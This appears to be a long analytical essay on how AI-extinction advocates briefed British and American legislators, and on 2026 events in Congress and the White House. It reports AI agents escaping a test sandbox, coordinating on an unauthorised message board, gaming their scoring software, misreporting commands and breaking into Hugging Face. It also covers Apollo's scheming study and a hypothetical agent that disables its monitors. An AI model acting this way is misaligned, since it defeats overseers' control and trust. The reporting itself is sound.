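The campaigner begins by quoting the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and handing the parliamentarian the list of signatories. She doesn't open with the claim herself because the parliamentarian would ask how AI could cause extinction, and a campaigner lacks the authority to answer convincingly. She explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If the parliamentarian is surprised that people building AI would sign the statement, she says that she was too,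 and that she wondered what worried them.

García Martínez then explains how AI works, under the slogan "AI is grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they make an AI model by having a network learn patterns from huge amounts of data. They cannot tell what the model is able to do by inspecting it. García Martínez cites Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, whose guess is that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of how such systems work. She adds that companies are building agents that act by themselves as well as tools that wait for instructions.

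She turns to loss of control only after this. She quotes Peter Kyle, who told the Munich conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". As evidence, she cites a 2024 study in which Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, found that leading models were capable of scheming, which means pursuing a goal while hiding it from people. She recommends a video about the results that is under two minutes long, and often mentions an article on the subject in *The Times*.

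She argues for regulation with an easily remembered comparison to bridges, medicines and aircraft. Engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, drug companies must run trials in stages, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it takes passengers. She argues that if AI is comparably dangerous, its developers should also have to prove that it is safe. However, engineers know how to calculate what a bridge will bear, while there is no agreed test of whether people can control an AI system. A rule modelled on bridges might therefore halt development until somebody invents such a test, a halt ControlAI would welcome, or it might let companies pass a test that proves little.

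Legislators also want to know whether voters care. García Martínez brings press cuttings, which legislators often ask to keep, and a ControlAI poll run with YouGov in which 87 per cent of Britons wanted developers to prove that AI systems are safe before release. Finally, she asks for public support and an introduction to a colleague.

### Answers to "science fiction" and "hype"

Some people García Martínez met found the danger hard to believe because the AI they knew was unimpressive. One aide told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". She answers such doubts with examples of AI systems behaving in worrying ways. Others assumed that a machine would have to be conscious or evil to scheme. She explains that the machine only has to work out that its developer's plan is not the best way to reach its own goal.

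A volunteer's *Meeting Cheat Sheet* for meetings with Congress, which draws on ControlAI's advice, includes a scripted reply to "sounds like science fiction". The reply is that the people building the technology are giving the warning, and that nuclear fission went from the laboratory to Hiroshima in under seven years. The first point is useful because it gives the legislator people to check with. The second has the weakness that one of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out, since it picks a strange idea that came true and ignores those that never did.

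When a parliamentarian suspects that executives are exaggerating to attract investors, García Martínez calls it a fair concern. She then points to Hinton's departure from Google and to employees who risked losing their shares to speak out, which is a good reply to the charge that everyone giving the warning stands to gain. The cheat sheet adds that companies seeking investment would play the risks down. This argument is weaker, because a product that might end the world also sounds very powerful to investors.

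The cheat sheet also contains a false claim. If a legislator objects that experts disagree, the volunteer is to reply that they disagree only about the size and timing of the risk, and that even the lowest estimate is 10 per cent. But the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI specialists was 5 per cent, so at least half of them gave a figure below 10 per cent. An aide who looked this up would have reason to distrust the rest of the briefing.

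### What the parliamentarians signed

Several aides and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". García Martínez (2026) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed one by February 2026. The aides' and MPs' mistake resembles that of people in the smoke experiment, who misread a danger because everyone else looked calm.

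The wording of ControlAI's statement made it easier to sign. It opens with a report that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing extinction risk a global priority, and a parliamentarian who thinks they are wrong could still truthfully agree that they have said it. Signatories then praise specialised AI for medicine and science, say that superintelligence would "compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. So even ControlAI's plain statement partly recasts extinction risk as a threat to security, which is the danger that signatories assert themselves.

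Support grew slowly at first, and the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win because they took the greatest risk. The number then rose steadily to between 40 and 50, after which supporters began introducing colleagues and the campaign spread faster. This is the kind of positive feedback that Baumgartner and Jones describe, although García Martínez also credits outside events, such as a scandal over sexualised deepfakes.

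*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026), an assessment by members of a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, reports 125 signatories as of 5 May 2026. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 7 per cent of the 650 MPs had signed. About half of those who met ControlAI before deciding went on to sign, up from a third a year earlier. The briefings may have improved, or later signatories may have felt safer signing because others already had.

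### How much weight the numbers can bear

Nearly all of this evidence comes from advocates describing their own work. lgonza declares a possible conflict of interest and gave ControlAI the chance to comment on the draft. The supporters' names are public, so the total is easier to trust than the account of why they signed.

The success rates cover only people who agreed to a meeting. Someone who thinks AI extinction is absurd is less likely to spend 45 minutes hearing about it, and those who decline are not counted. It is also unknown how the same parliamentarians would have reacted to a briefing about cyberattacks. ControlAI could have tested this by randomly dividing the members it wrote to, inviting half to discuss extinction and half to discuss cyberattacks, and comparing replies, signatures and later questions in Parliament.

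Signing was also easy, since it commits nobody to vote for a bill or spend money, though early supporters did risk ridicule. lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds its recruitment among the fastest. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians. But speed is a poor measure of influence. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign mostly made the easy request that MPs sign a parliamentary motion, and it still helped produce the Climate Change Act of 2008.

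Despite these objections, the signatures show that the aides and MPs who gave ControlAI its early advice were wrong to claim that no legislator would sign, since even a few signatures disprove that claim. The evidence does not establish that plain speech works better than translation, or that it changes what governments do.

ControlAI has had much less contact with ministers than with backbenchers. lgonza counted 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one between ministers and ControlAI. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, an MP who supports the campaign, proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to give ministers a last-resort power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. By early May the House of Commons had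 not considered it.

### Taking the method to Washington

ControlAI began briefing Congress in mid-2025. With little more than one full-time adviser, it met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices in about nine months, lgonza reports. ControlAI has also helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their representatives. These figures measure effort rather than support and cannot be compared with the British signatures.

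The request is also more demanding than the British statement. ControlAI asks for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, and will not support measures that do not reduce extinction risk, such as a moratorium on data centres. Other advocates in Washington had found that when they raised a ban or pause, they got blank stares and the meeting soon ended. ControlAI had an advantage over them because it could tell American offices that dozens of British legislators from several parties had already signed the British statement.

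Advocates in Washington who describe the danger plainly also look for a sympathetic part of government to handle it. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* tells volunteers to ask members of Congress to request a classified briefing from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and to seek a ban on superintelligence through the powers of the defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies. These advocates may accept fitting the risk into a familiar category when choosing who should deal with it, even if they refuse to do so when describing it.

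### What each approach can cost

Advocates who describe AI risk in familiar terms, such as hacking, may get an agency that handles only the risks they described. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* noted that CAISI's 2025 remit did not mention loss of control. An advocate who had spent two years warning about hackers could count that remit as a success, but would still have no office to approach about an AI system that resists being shut down.

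Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, thinks any attempt to recast extinction risk as a more familiar threat is a mistake. He argues in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that people notice when an advocate is pressing a point he considers secondary, and trust him less. He also thinks that measures against AI-assisted terrorists will not stop a company from building superintelligence, and that there may not be time to move officials gradually from one subject to the other.

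Soares's best-known evidence is a dinner with an elected official. The other guests went no further than suggesting that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping people out, and that it could start within three years. Soares does not name the official. He acknowledges in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that some colleagues think politicians at such dinners say what their guests want to hear.

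Many people sincerely fear both engineered pandemics and loss of control, so advocates who emphasize the first to legislators are not all being dishonest. A narrow mandate can also leave room for wider work, as it did at Britain's AI Security Institute after it was renamed from the AI Safety Institute.

Soares and a friend who helped write California's SB 1047 drew opposite lessons from its veto. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have passed. Soares had wanted it to mention extinction and impose tougher rules. He thought politicians saw a modest reporting bill and concluded that it was ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for more. He acknowledges that the veto fits both explanations.

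The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that Wasil had helped to start, proposed licences for advanced AI, with independent auditors, but also drafted narrower bills on whistleblowers and cybersecurity. It held more than 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, according to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, then ran out of money and closed most of its operations. Its closure is better evidence about its donors than about its message, but it also shows that advocates need funding to sustain the years of meetings that legislators may need.

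Plain speech can damage an advocate's credibility. Omaar told senators in 2023 that talk of "God-like AI" reminded her of the "God particle", a subatomic particle whose nickname came from a popular book. Opponents can mock a striking phrase, and may go on to mock the evidence too. In 2025, some members of Congress praised Soares and Yudkowsky's book privately but none would endorse it in public, and they seemed to be wary of this risk.

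Former security officials were bolder. MIRI approached about seven national security professionals, and five gave the book strong praise. A sixth was Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He doubted that AI was heading towards human extinction but wrote that his doubt might be "a failure of imagination".

Speaking plainly about the risk may also tie the issue to one political camp. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* proposes a new agency and prison sentences of up to 20 years. Republicans who share his fear may hesitate to support his bill.

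*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, warns that if AI safety becomes one party's cause, the other will turn against it, as happened with climate change in the United States. The essay recommends talking to the public about closer harms, partly because a British trial found that extinction was the least effective subject for getting people to act. It accepts, however, that extinction persuaded parliamentarians. There is some reason to hope from Britain that speaking plainly about the risk need not divide parties, since ControlAI's supporters include both Labour and Conservative members, and García Martínez found that a member's background affected how a meeting went more than their party did.

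### One briefing, written two ways

Suppose testers let a new AI agent loose on a copy of a water company's control system. It breaks in within four hours. In 3 of 50 trials it also switches off the software that the testers are using to watch it, although nobody has told it to. An advocate has one page to give a member of the House committee that oversees homeland security. She could write this:

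> Criminals and hostile states will soon be able to buy an AI agent that broke into a copy of a water company's controls in four hours. Many small water companies run old software and have nobody on duty at night. An attack could leave a town without safe water for a week. Please support $20 million for the federal cybersecurity agency to help these companies repair their systems by next summer.

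Or she could write this:

Advocates have told legislators that developers cannot fully predict what the AI systems they train will do. They note that in 2023 the heads of leading AI companies said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They also cite tests in which a new agent switched off the software testers were using to watch it in 3 of 50 trials, and they warn that people might be unable to stop a far more capable system that did the same. They have asked legislators to say publicly that no company should build such a system until it can show that people would stay in control.

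The page about water gives the member of Congress a threat, a vulnerability, a consequence and a sum of money. She can put the request into a spending bill. CISA already knows how to do the work, and a year later it can report how many water companies it has helped. But the page leaves out the 3 trials, so nobody at CISA has a reason to investigate them. Improving water companies' security would also do nothing about an AI agent that escaped from its developer's computers.

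The page about extinction describes what the advocate actually fears, but it goes from three odd trials to the end of humanity in a few sentences, and a sceptical colleague will want to know what happens in between. Her committee does not decide what AI companies may build, so she may well ask what she can do about it, as one British parliamentarian asked García Martínez. She can make a public statement, but no agency has to act on it.

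The advocate could add two sentences to the page about water, one reporting the 3 trials and one asking that some of the $20 million fund research into why they happened. The member could still support the request as cybersecurity, and an official would have written authority to study loss of control. Soares would correctly object that a study cannot stop a company from building the more capable system.

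## 2026: incidents and insider warnings change the mood in Congress

Members of Congress heard warnings about hacking and extinction in 2026. In the spring, AI companies showed them what a new model could do to insecure software. In July, OpenAI's test systems hacked into another company, and in September, AI researchers said publicly that the technology they were building might kill everyone. Dozens of members then called for action, but their leaders scheduled almost none before the November elections.

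### A question about destruction

On 16 April a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with executives and academics on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Members raised various worries, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article that Rep. Dave Min's office posted. One was alarmed that federal workers might be giving chatbots sensitive data, and another asked about fake pornography. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill. Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

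Three years earlier, a reporter's question about everyone dying had drawn laughter in the White House press room, but Crane got a serious answer from Robert Atkinson, the founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. Atkinson's colleague Hodan Omaar had told senators in 2023 that talk of "God-like AI" was storytelling. Atkinson said he did not think AI was going to kill people, but he wanted the government to "seriously fund AI safety research" because people needed to know much more about how the models work. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, used science fiction as a compliment when he compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek*.

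The roundtable produced no bill. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would act before "the house is on fire". It was new for a legislator, rather than an advocate, to ask about destruction, and for a sceptic to answer by requesting research money.

### Watching a model find the holes

Many members at the roundtable were worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding flaws in software that the company let only selected customers use it. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reported that Congress had paid little attention to AI after Senator Schumer's closed meetings in 2023, until news of Mythos arrived. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who wanted the government to test advanced models, told the site, "It's here." Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce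 Committee and wanted to override state AI laws, spoke of "very real downside risks".

In April OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the House Homeland Security Committee on their models' hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports. In May Anthropic gave the committee a live demonstration of Mythos working through software vulnerabilities. An aide told GovExec (2026) it was one of the first anyone had given Congress. The chairman of the committee's cybersecurity panel planned a hearing, and Democrats asked for a classified briefing, according to CyberScoop.

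Earlier advocates had brought legislators lists of signatories and videos of experiments. Now members could see the hacking ability for themselves instead of relying on predictions. The aide concluded from the demonstration that federal agencies urgently needed to use such models to repair their own software before criminals or foreign enemies attacked it. This was a reasonable response to a hacking tool, but it involved using more AI and did not address what to do if a model acted against its developer's wishes.

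### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal server, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models and data. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials but found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

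More detail came out on 26 August. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, and one from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* summarises their findings. More than 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work independently found a way to use an unauthorised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI's software scored their performance so that they could fool it. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had in places misrepresented which commands they had run.

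Until then, the evidence for loss of control had come from laboratory studies and theory. This incident had a real victim, and no human had intended the attack. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models' actions were "misaligned" with the goals of their tasks. Policymakers had for years often treated such abilities as a concern for the future, as Branch observed in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026). By September, Anthropic and Meta had reported break-ins by their own agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*.

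The incident was still far from a catastrophe. OpenAI had deliberately loosened the safeguards and given the models hacking tasks, so customers using an ordinary chatbot would not have seen the same behaviour. People could still regain control, so it was not loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*'s strict sense. It was more like the fault in the racing-game agent, except that these agents could break into other people's computers to improve their scores.

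### A bill that was already written

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI said its models were responsible, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency, including a loss of control. A company that ignored the order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

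*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, calls the danger "no longer theoretical" and gives the Hugging Face break-in as its first example. But the draft of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part, so the incident cannot have prompted the bill. It gave Lieu and Moran an example that nobody could call fiction. Similarly, the White House had already decided to ask for more asteroid funding before the explosion over Chelyabinsk.

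The bill also drew support from groups that describe the risk very differently. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had warned the April roundtable about America losing its lead in AI, compared shutdown controls to the brakes that let a car go fast. ControlAI's American director, Connor Leahy, supported the bill as a step in the right direction but said more work was needed on the risk of extinction.

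Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence also came before the September panic. He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on 3 September in a release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They quoted messages the OpenAI agents had sent one another, including "We should obey collective". They also wanted to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. The same day, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed voluntary standards for using AI agents safely, as Common Dreams reported.

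Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists some of the Sanders bill's criteria for superintelligence, including the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents had already got into secured systems without permission. A legislator could therefore support the ban because of what AI systems had recently done, without having to imagine a machine far cleverer than people.

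### A researcher resigns

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people developing AI sincerely thought it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

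Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to The Indian Express. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction could happen "in the next few years".

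Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been giving similar warnings for years, yet Coxon, a junior employee who had been there four months, got 142 million views on X. Axios credits the timing and tone. Coxon wrote seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, when Washington was already uneasy, and he used plain words, whereas executives tend to balance a warning with a promise.

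Coxon also had an answer to the suspicion that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its employees had to stay six months before they owned any of their shares. In an interview described in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon said he had left before then, so he had nothing to gain from a higher share price. Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic, which made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. Sam Silverman, a technology policy adviser, said in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* that most politicians had never heard from a researcher. Some senators had, at Schumer's meetings, but most members of Congress had not attended those.

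The posts were weaker evidence than the break-in. They made public what some well-informed people believed, but included no new measurement of what AI systems could do, and the 10 per cent figure is one man's judgement. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a rival, but feared that the pressure to win would lead companies to skip steps later. He also said that some things that once seemed like science fiction, such as models recognising that someone was testing them, had become a routine part of his work.

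### Dozens of members, four working days

Within a day, Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first". Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a regulator like those for nuclear power and aircraft, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted urgent safety talks with China. Sanders invited senators to a closed briefing that was to feature Geoffrey Hinton, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for action, as Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

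Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September to open an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. He cited researchers' warnings of existential threats and accused OpenAI of letting the tests continue when it knew its agents were misbehaving. METR's assessment had not established when OpenAI found out, and Hawley gave the gaps in that assessment as a reason to demand documents. A Republican chairman was now treating rogue AI as a disaster that his panel should oversee, even though RAND's 2024 assessment had found little that disaster agencies could do about it.

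Cruz was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, on a bill about a more familiar danger, catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites people following the talks who said it was the only viable option before 2027. Cruz had just called AI "scary stuff" on television, but the bill he described was about AI helping people to make weapons, whereas Coxon had warned mainly that companies would lose control of their own systems. Government testing of models, which Klobuchar wanted to require, might still detect some of the risk Coxon described.

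House leaders showed less urgency. Members had four working days left before the elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time on a bill about the data centres that run AI. He gave no sign of planning anything broader. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority.

There were good reasons to doubt that the mood would last. According to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, Congress had done little to follow up the recommendations that Schumer's group published in 2024. Congress can also fail to regulate technology companies when the risk doesn't sound like science fiction. A bipartisan bill to protect children online had stalled repeatedly, though hardly anyone thought that danger was imaginary.

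### The members who were not persuaded

One senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong. The member said people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility, but conceded that Congress needed "a better handle" on AI. The member supported a special committee on AI partly because its staff could learn the subject so that the member's own staff would not have to.

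That is a defensible approach for busy legislators. They cannot personally check a forecast of human extinction, and people who predict the end of the world have a poor record. But a legislator who discounts predictions for being extreme will discount true warnings as much as false ones. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent also leaves a chance of nearly 90 per cent that humanity survives the decade, so a member who expects people to survive could agree with him and still think the risk far too high.

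Moran had co-written the kill-switch bill, but after Coxon's posts he wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". In July he had said that AI would keep advancing "and it should". He thought people should be able to switch off a dangerous system, but he didn't conclude that companies should stop building more capable ones. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will also consider the people who would die because of a delay.

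Others suspected a campaign. Cruz and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, shared posts about whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI and give money to liberal causes. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports President Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for government regulation "naked political activism". Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Some of the groups had ties to people at Anthropic, so the question was fair to ask. But even if friends had helped him time his posts for the greatest effect, that would have no bearing on whether AI was dangerous.

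### From science fiction to hoax

On 10 September President Trump told reporters he was concerned that China might win the race to develop AI, but not that AI would lead to human extinction. Two days later Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk echoed him. On 14 September Trump replied with six posts on his own social network. "I am the Hoax Buster," he wrote, according to Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’*. He said the latest hoax was that AI would destroy the world and that robots would march into American cities, and called it wilder than the investigation into his links with Russia or the "Global Warming Scam". Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reports that he also accused Democrats of promoting the fear and linked it to the opposition to data centres.

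The marching robots came from the same films people had in mind in 2015, but the accusation had changed. When Andrew Ng joked about Mars, he meant that the danger was too distant to work on. He could believe that people who disagreed were sincere, and new evidence could change his mind, such as a machine doing something he had thought was decades away.

Calling a warning a hoax accuses the people giving it of lying. More evidence from them does not help, because anyone who believes the accusation will treat each new report as part of the deception. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes Trump as translating a long technical debate into the "partisan grammar" of his movement, in which what matters is who is attacking the president. Sacks had already spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, and he and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the latest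 alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) linked to the elections.

The two dismissals also put different pressure on officials. In 2016 a civil servant who worked on superintelligence risked looking silly to colleagues. In September 2026 Trump was calling opponents of AI and data centres "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", so a Republican who worked on it risked looking disloyal. Advocates can reduce embarrassment by finding respectable people to go first, as ControlAI did in Britain, but that may not help with a charge of disloyalty unless those people are Republicans.

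The new label, "hoax," is partly a sign of how far the warnings had spread, since a hoax needs people who believe it. Nobody would have bothered to accuse AI researchers of one in 2015, when few voters had heard of them.

The parts of the accusation that can be checked do not hold up well. Hugging Face, the victim, reported the break-in and suspected an AI agent before OpenAI admitted anything. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its assessment. Trump asked why the companies would want rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". It is a good question, and one simple answer is that some of the companies believe what they say. But the question fits badly with the older suspicion that companies warn of extinction because it is good for business.

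Trump rejected the idea of an AI takeover, and with it calls to slow the industry, while his administration treated AI-assisted hacking as a real threat. Speaking by phone to a technology conference that day, he said "the whole thing is a hoax", then added that "we have to be a little bit careful", according to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*. He had earlier said he favoured kill switches, and in June he had signed an order that set up government checks of the most advanced models for national security risks, as Financial Express' *AI kill switch coming soon* notes.

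Some Republicans carried on despite the president's posts. In November Moran became a co-chair of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It is impossible to say how many others the posts persuaded to keep quiet.

### What the voters were angry about

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC News exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, a total of 56 per cent. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy still ranked higher. Crowell & Moring describe the same 56 per cent as voters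 moved by "AI and data centers", which makes the result sound more like a judgement on AI itself.

Data centres use a lot of electricity and water, and many people do not want to live beside one. In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 per cent opposed building them in their community, including 52 per cent of Republicans. The survey also asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, the researchers' article in Talking Points Memo, describes the answers.

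| Reason for opposing data centres | Share of respondents, % |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28 |
| Noise and other effects on quality of life | 15 |
| General distrust of AI and the industry | 13 |
| Higher utility bills | 10 |

Only the third reason could include fear of catastrophe, and it probably covers many other concerns. One person in that group wanted AI "proven safe" before companies used it on a massive scale, which could refer to rogue agents or bad medical advice. The survey took place before Coxon resigned, so it may understate how many people were thinking about extinction by November. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found a similar mixture on election day. Most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and those voters opposed data centres near them, but "harm" could mean job losses or human extinction.

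Jobs may matter more than the table suggests. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said data centres represented voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI, as well as rising energy prices and distrust of big technology companies. He campaigns for AI safety and had endorsed the kill-switch bill, so he had good reason to call the result a vote about catastrophe if he thought that was plausible.

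The issue probably helped Democrats, though how much is uncertain. In the August survey, opponents of data centres favoured Democratic House candidates by 48 per cent to 25, and a link remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and background. But people who already disliked Trump may have turned against data centres because he promoted them. Where voters could decide on data centres directly, they approved 40 of 41 measures to restrict construction, including an outright ban in Ohio.

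Some of the winners did care about catastrophe. Scott Wiener, who had written several of California's AI laws, won a House seat on a platform that included federal rules on catastrophic risk, and Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, wanted to ban superintelligence. William Lawrence, also from Michigan, built his House campaign on opposition to local data centres and called for a pause in AI development, so anyone who voted for him because of an electricity bill also helped elect an opponent of rapid AI progress.

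The existing Congress turned first to the costs voters had complained about. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from paying for data centres' electricity. Lieu still planned to push for his kill switch in the next Congress.

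## 2026: intelligence and defence officials take the lead

While Congress argued about AI in 2026, President Trump decided himself which agencies would deal with its risks. In June he made the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for judging which new models were so good at hacking that the government should see them before release. In October he put the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of a task force on AI as a whole. By then the Commerce Department's testing centre, which the Biden administration had founded for this kind of work, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its results.

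### An order about hacking

Early in 2026 some administration officials publicly compared the oversight they were planning to that of the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. The draft order they produced in May was much milder, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) points out. It asked developers to cooperate voluntarily and ruled out any licensing system.

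Trump withdrew even this draft amid concerns that it could make the United States less competitive in AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. Defense One called it "business-friendlier" in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

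Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director uses the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, can give the government early access. The developer and the government then choose other organisations to receive the model before the public, so that hospitals or power companies, for example, can repair their software first.

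The Commerce Department has a minor part. BGR notes that officials added the commerce secretary to the list of people to consult only after the May draft. He is to advise on the scheme's design through the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but the order does not require the NSA's director to consult him or NIST about which models the scheme covers.

The Commerce centre had already tested some unreleased models before the president's order. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), nevertheless called the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating advanced models before release, which suggests that the centre's work was easy to overlook.

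The order defines a covered model solely by its skill at hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, even if it hid what it was doing from its developer or could help a novice make a biological virus. The order provided no new money, but told the budget office to find out whether existing grant programmes had spare funds for AI that detects software flaws.

In August the White House showed an outline of the voluntary scheme to a handful of technology companies but did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked for them, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, IAPP reports. Until the White House releases the scheme, outsiders cannot tell whether it includes any questions for companies about loss of control.

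### What the renaming changed

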